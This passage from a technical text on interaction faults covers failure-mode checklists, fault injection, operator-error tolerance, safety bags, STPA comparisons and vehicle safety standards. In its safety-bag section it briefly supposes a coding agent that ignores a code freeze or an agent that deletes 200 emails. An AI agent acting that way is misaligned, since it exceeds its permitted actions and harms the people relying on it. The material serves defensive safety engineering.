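*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a more detailed search of the exchanges between a person and an AI system. ("Left shifting" means doing the work earlier in development.) The analyst draws the person's activities and the machine's side by side, each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She marks every point where information passes between the two cycles and checks it against a standard list of failure modes, adapted to the application. She then traces each failure's causes and effects.

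For information that the machine gives the person, part of the list consists of questions about the machine's output. The rover examples are added here:

| Property | Question | How the rover might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | How often is the output acceptable? | One proposed route in ten is bad |
| **Bias** | Do the bad outputs have a pattern? | Most of the bad routes cross sand |
| **Variability** | Does the same input give the same output? | It proposes two different routes from one map |
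| **Stability** | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | Moving one pebble on the map reverses the route |
| **Uncertainty** | Does the machine take account of confidence and report it? | It presents a guess and a certainty in the same way |
| **Robustness** | Does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | In a dust storm, the routes become useless at once |

The analyst also considers whether the person will use the output as the designer intended. She may misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

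Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier. In the invented case, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the system recommends where to place it in the landing order. The recommendation might change too often, or the controller might take too long to understand it.

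The researchers traced both the effects and the causes of a hard-to-understand recommendation. The controller might give up on the system and ignore even its good advice, or follow a recommendation she doesn't understand. The cause might be that the landing order changes whenever the data change slightly, or that the data are unlike those the designers planned for. A clearer screen would not remove either cause, but designers could stop small changes in the data from altering the order, or warn the controller when conditions approach the system's limits.

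Larwood and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and mean it to supplement established methods. They have no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and they did not test whether analysts who use the list find more faults. Their published table fills in only messages from the machine to the person, so it does not cover the wrong "No" that a person sent to the Waymo car.

### Putting faults into messages

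In fault injection, engineers introduce faults to find out how a system handles them. Powell and colleagues used this technique when they deliberately damaged a planner's domain model. It also works on messages between a planner and an executive. Engineers record a normal run, repeat it with one message changed, and compare the results.

Engineers can introduce each of the four kinds of mismatch in a test. They can drop a message to imitate a physical mismatch, put letters in a number field for a syntactic one, and convert metres to feet without changing the label for a semantic one. For a temporal mismatch, they can delay a message or swap the order of two messages. For example, they might delay the rover's position fix by two minutes. If the rover checks the time on the message, it rejects the fix. If it is standing still, the old fix does no harm. But if it is driving at ten centimetres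 a second and accepts the fix, its recorded position will be wrong by 12 metres. The test has then exposed a vulnerability, which is that the rover doesn't check the message's age.

The number of runs grows quickly. Testing six changes to each of ten message types on four terrains, with three repetitions, takes 720 runs, and none of them includes two faults at once.

Fault injection shows what happens if a message is wrong, but not whether real messages will be wrong. If engineers had divided Mars Climate Orbiter's impulse figures by 4.45 before launch, they might have learned that the navigation software accepted them, but not that SM_FORCES would write figures too small by that same factor. The method also depends on testers thinking of the right change. The team in the desert could have injected a thousand damaged messages without testing a long period with no messages.

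The receiver of an injected fault can also be a person, as in the trials that put errors into physicians' advice and Anthropic's test that put dangerous commands in permission requests. An organisation could run similar tests in its own workplace to estimate how often its staff catch mistakes, as long as no injected mistake can do real harm.

### Catching an operator's mistakes

Some faults will get past all of these methods, so a system also needs defences while it runs. In their 2004 paper, Lussier and colleagues outlined how software can tolerate an operator's accidental mistakes. The software can detect a mistake with a task model or with information from diverse sources, then replace the mistaken action, either automatically or after the operator approves. Engineers should then find out why the operator made the mistake and remove the cause.

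A task model describes the steps of a job and their usual order. For a drive, the rover's operator folds the arm, checks the route and sends "go". If she sends "go" with the arm still extended, the software can warn her. Her mistake in the drilling accident would be harder to catch, because extending the arm is a normal step when the rover has stopped. The task model would have to distinguish a parked rover from a resting one, which the operator failed to do.

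Diverse sources of information help when they can be checked against each other. Suppose the operator types 100 metres as the distance to a target but has also marked the target on a map at 10 metres. The software can detect the conflict without knowing which figure is right.

Whether the software should correct the mistake automatically depends on how often its flags are wrong. Suppose the operator mistypes 5 of every 1,000 commands, and the software flags 95 per cent of the mistyped commands and 1 per cent of the correct ones. For every 1,000 commands, it will flag about 5 mistyped ones and 10 correct ones. Replacing all of them automatically would change two correct commands for every mistake it fixed, so it is better to ask the operator. But if she is asked constantly, she may start approving corrections without reading them, as users of coding agents do.

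In read-back, the receiver repeats a message back to the sender, who checks it, as pilots and air traffic controllers do with instructions. If pilots mishear one instruction in 100 and controllers catch nine in ten of those mistakes, one instruction in 1,000 is misheard and not corrected.

The rover should confirm a command by reporting what it is about to do, for example by drawing an arrow on the operator's map, because repeating the command doesn't expose a difference in meaning. If the operator sends "heading 90" to mean east and the rover interprets it differently, the rover can reply "heading 90" and still turn the wrong way. It can also report how it interprets silence. If the rover in the desert had sent "no reply received, leaving in 30 seconds", the operator would have known how it was interpreting her silence. Sending that message takes one line of code, although it would not help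 if the radio link had failed.

### What a safety bag cannot see

A safety bag is a component that intercepts commands from users or other software and rejects those that break a fixed set of safety rules. LAAS built a component with a similar role, the Request and Resource Checker, into its robots. It sits between the executive and the functional layer and compares each request with the robot's current state and with conditions that engineers set during development. On the invented rover, such a checker could reject any drive over a slope steeper than 20 degrees, whether the operator or the planner requested it.

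A safety bag's rules can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly even when the decision mechanism is not, which makes safety bags attractive for learned systems. For example, removing a coding agent's write access during a freeze provides protection that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the word "freeze".

A safety bag that judges commands separately can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose two rovers face each other 10 metres apart, and each has a safety bag that rejects any drive ending less than 2 metres from an obstacle. Each rover's planner now requests a drive of 5 metres straight ahead:

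| Command | Distance left if the other rover stays put | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 drives 5 metres | 5 metres | Allowed |
| Rover 2 drives 5 metres | 5 metres | Allowed |
| Both drive 5 metres | 0 metres | Nobody checks |

Tightening the rule to 6 metres would prevent this collision, but it would also stop either rover from approaching a rock. It would be better for each rover to reserve its path before moving. Once rover 1 has reserved 5 metres, rover 2's safety bag can treat that space as occupied and refuse any conflicting move. The rovers would then need a reliable connection and a rule for simultaneous requests, so this repair could introduce new interaction faults.

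Sequences of actions cause a similar problem. A rule that allows an agent to delete one email also allows it to delete 200, unless the safety bag counts the deletions. The rules can check only the facts available to them, so if the rover's map wrongly shows firm ground, the safety bag will let the rover drive into soft sand.

A safety bag can also surprise the people it protects. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft and are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft blocked them until switches on the wheels detected its weight. The switches did not activate after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The rule was reasonable, but pilots also need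 to know when it has blocked their command and what to do next.

Defences may also conflict with one another. Suppose the rover's executive responds to a low battery by driving into sunlight, but its safety bag forbids driving on a low battery. The rover then stays in the shade until its battery runs out. *A skill fault model for autonomous systems* notes that engineers may place such mechanisms in several layers of a robot or in external devices, and that no generic technique guarantees their consistency. It proposes a common fault model for the layer between planning and low-level control, and its researchers applied the model to a real drone. A priority rule may be enough for conflicts that engineers can foresee.

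### When a person's answer looks wrong

A machine that asks a person for help can check the answer against its own evidence. Suppose a driverless car is 80 per cent sure that the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its signals on, and asks a remote worker who answers such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) The worker says "No". By Bayes' rule,

odds that the bus is signalling = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.082

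The probability is about 7.5 per cent. The answer is probably right, but the car should still wait, because a short delay is much less harmful than hitting a child. If a second worker independently says "No", the probability falls to about 0.2 per cent.

The second opinion is much less useful if both workers look at the same dim picture. The car could send a new picture or ask a different question, such as whether the red lights are flashing. It could also have a fixed rule, which no one can override, never to pass a bus with its stop arm out. But then a bus with its arm stuck out might block the car for a long time, with no way for the remote worker to help. A company has to decide which mistakes people should be able to correct and which rules they should not be able to override.

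All of these checks require a safe way to wait while they run. A car can usually stop, but the two crews over Überlingen had to act within seconds. Checks also add work, so if every doubtful answer requires a second worker, a power cut will produce an even longer queue. A circuit breaker can pause a feedback loop without anyone having to decide which message was wrong.

### How well the methods work

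Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has been compared with older techniques many times and that it always found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. But Leveson invented the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

The results were much closer in a comparison on a collision-avoidance system for cars, where FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Only 13 were the same, so STPA missed eight that FMEA found. STPA did better on interaction hazards, missing none that FMEA found. Neither method found any hazard due to human error, perhaps because the system involved little human input. The comparison covered too few hazards to show which method is better in general.

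The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. If the two sets of findings were independent, the total would be 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36, about six more than the 30 hazards the methods found together. The real number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is likely to be hard to find with the other. Using two methods seems wiser than relying on one, at least where an accident would be serious.

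Experience outside research is mostly favourable. Teikari reviewed STPA and three older techniques for control systems in nuclear plants, described practical experience with STPA as very positive, and noted that in some systems it had found faults the older techniques had overlooked. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024) reports that the engineers who keep Google's online services running adopted Leveson's approach as their systems grew more complex. A summary on BestHub describes the kind of incident they want to prevent. In 2021, a program that adjusts computing resources received wrong figures for how much a service was using and set the service's allowance far too low. The reduction took effect weeks later and caused a major outage, so an engineer who had looked for this dangerous state would have had weeks to correct it.

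Such accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because organisations rarely publish an analysis that found nothing. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue that safe teamwork between people and machines in new kinds of electric aircraft requires a body of knowledge built on relevant, reproducible research. Neogi is not an opponent of STPA-Teaming, having helped develop the framework behind it.

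Reports conflict on how much time and effort systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) takes. According to *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), engineers who studied how drivers interact with a four-wheel-drive system found STPA much faster than the alternatives. Test engineers on a scaled demonstrator aircraft in the Netherlands found STPA harder to learn and had trouble linking its results to specific hardware and software failures. The time it takes probably depends a good deal on the analysts' experience and how detailed they make the control structure.

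The results also depend on the analyst. Two teams can draw different control structures for the same system and think of different situations. Leveson and Thomas reply that some differences don't matter. For example, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss a problem with it in the third step but should find the same problem in the fourth. Other researchers have written a more formal version of the early part of STPA to make it less ambiguous. This can help two teams apply the rules the same way, but it can't supply a fact that neither team knows.

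Language models could make the paperwork easier. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an early experiment, tested several ways of dividing the work between experts and ChatGPT. In the simplest, the researchers gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the method and the system, an automatic emergency brake. It listed steps close to those in the handbook, beginning with the system's boundaries and main hazards, but left out the losses. That model is long out of date, and newer ones can probably fill in a more convincing table, though not necessarily a correct one. To find the clash over silence, a model would need both the rover's code and the operator's manual, and an engineer reviewing its list could easily overlook what was missing. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google still describes STPA as a human-driven process, though it is adapting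 the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a standard for automated vehicles published in 2022, addresses some of these faults. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. These hazards may come from an inadequate specification, from performance limits, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse includes a driver misunderstanding which tasks the car has taken over, but not deliberate abuse of a feature.

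The standard requires developers to sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road. This approach suits interaction faults well because a car and its driver can each behave as expected and still cause a hazard. However, calling the driver's part "misuse" can imply that she is to blame, even when the design made the mistake more likely.

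UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver's supervision. Its third edition, from 2023, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover interactions with people, including passengers, pedestrians, other road users and maintenance workers. The standard includes long lists of prompts to help developers find hazards they might overlook. It doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA or set a pass mark for performance, so the quality of the safety case depends heavily on the developers and assessors.

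UL 4600 also requires developers to measure, during operation, whether the claims in the safety case still hold. This helps find faults that stay dormant until conditions change. A robotaxi company might claim, for example, that remote workers will answer requests quickly enough to keep cars from blocking traffic. If it tracked waiting times against the number of cars on the road and rehearsed a sudden surge in requests, it could discover that the claim was failing before a power cut caused a real surge.
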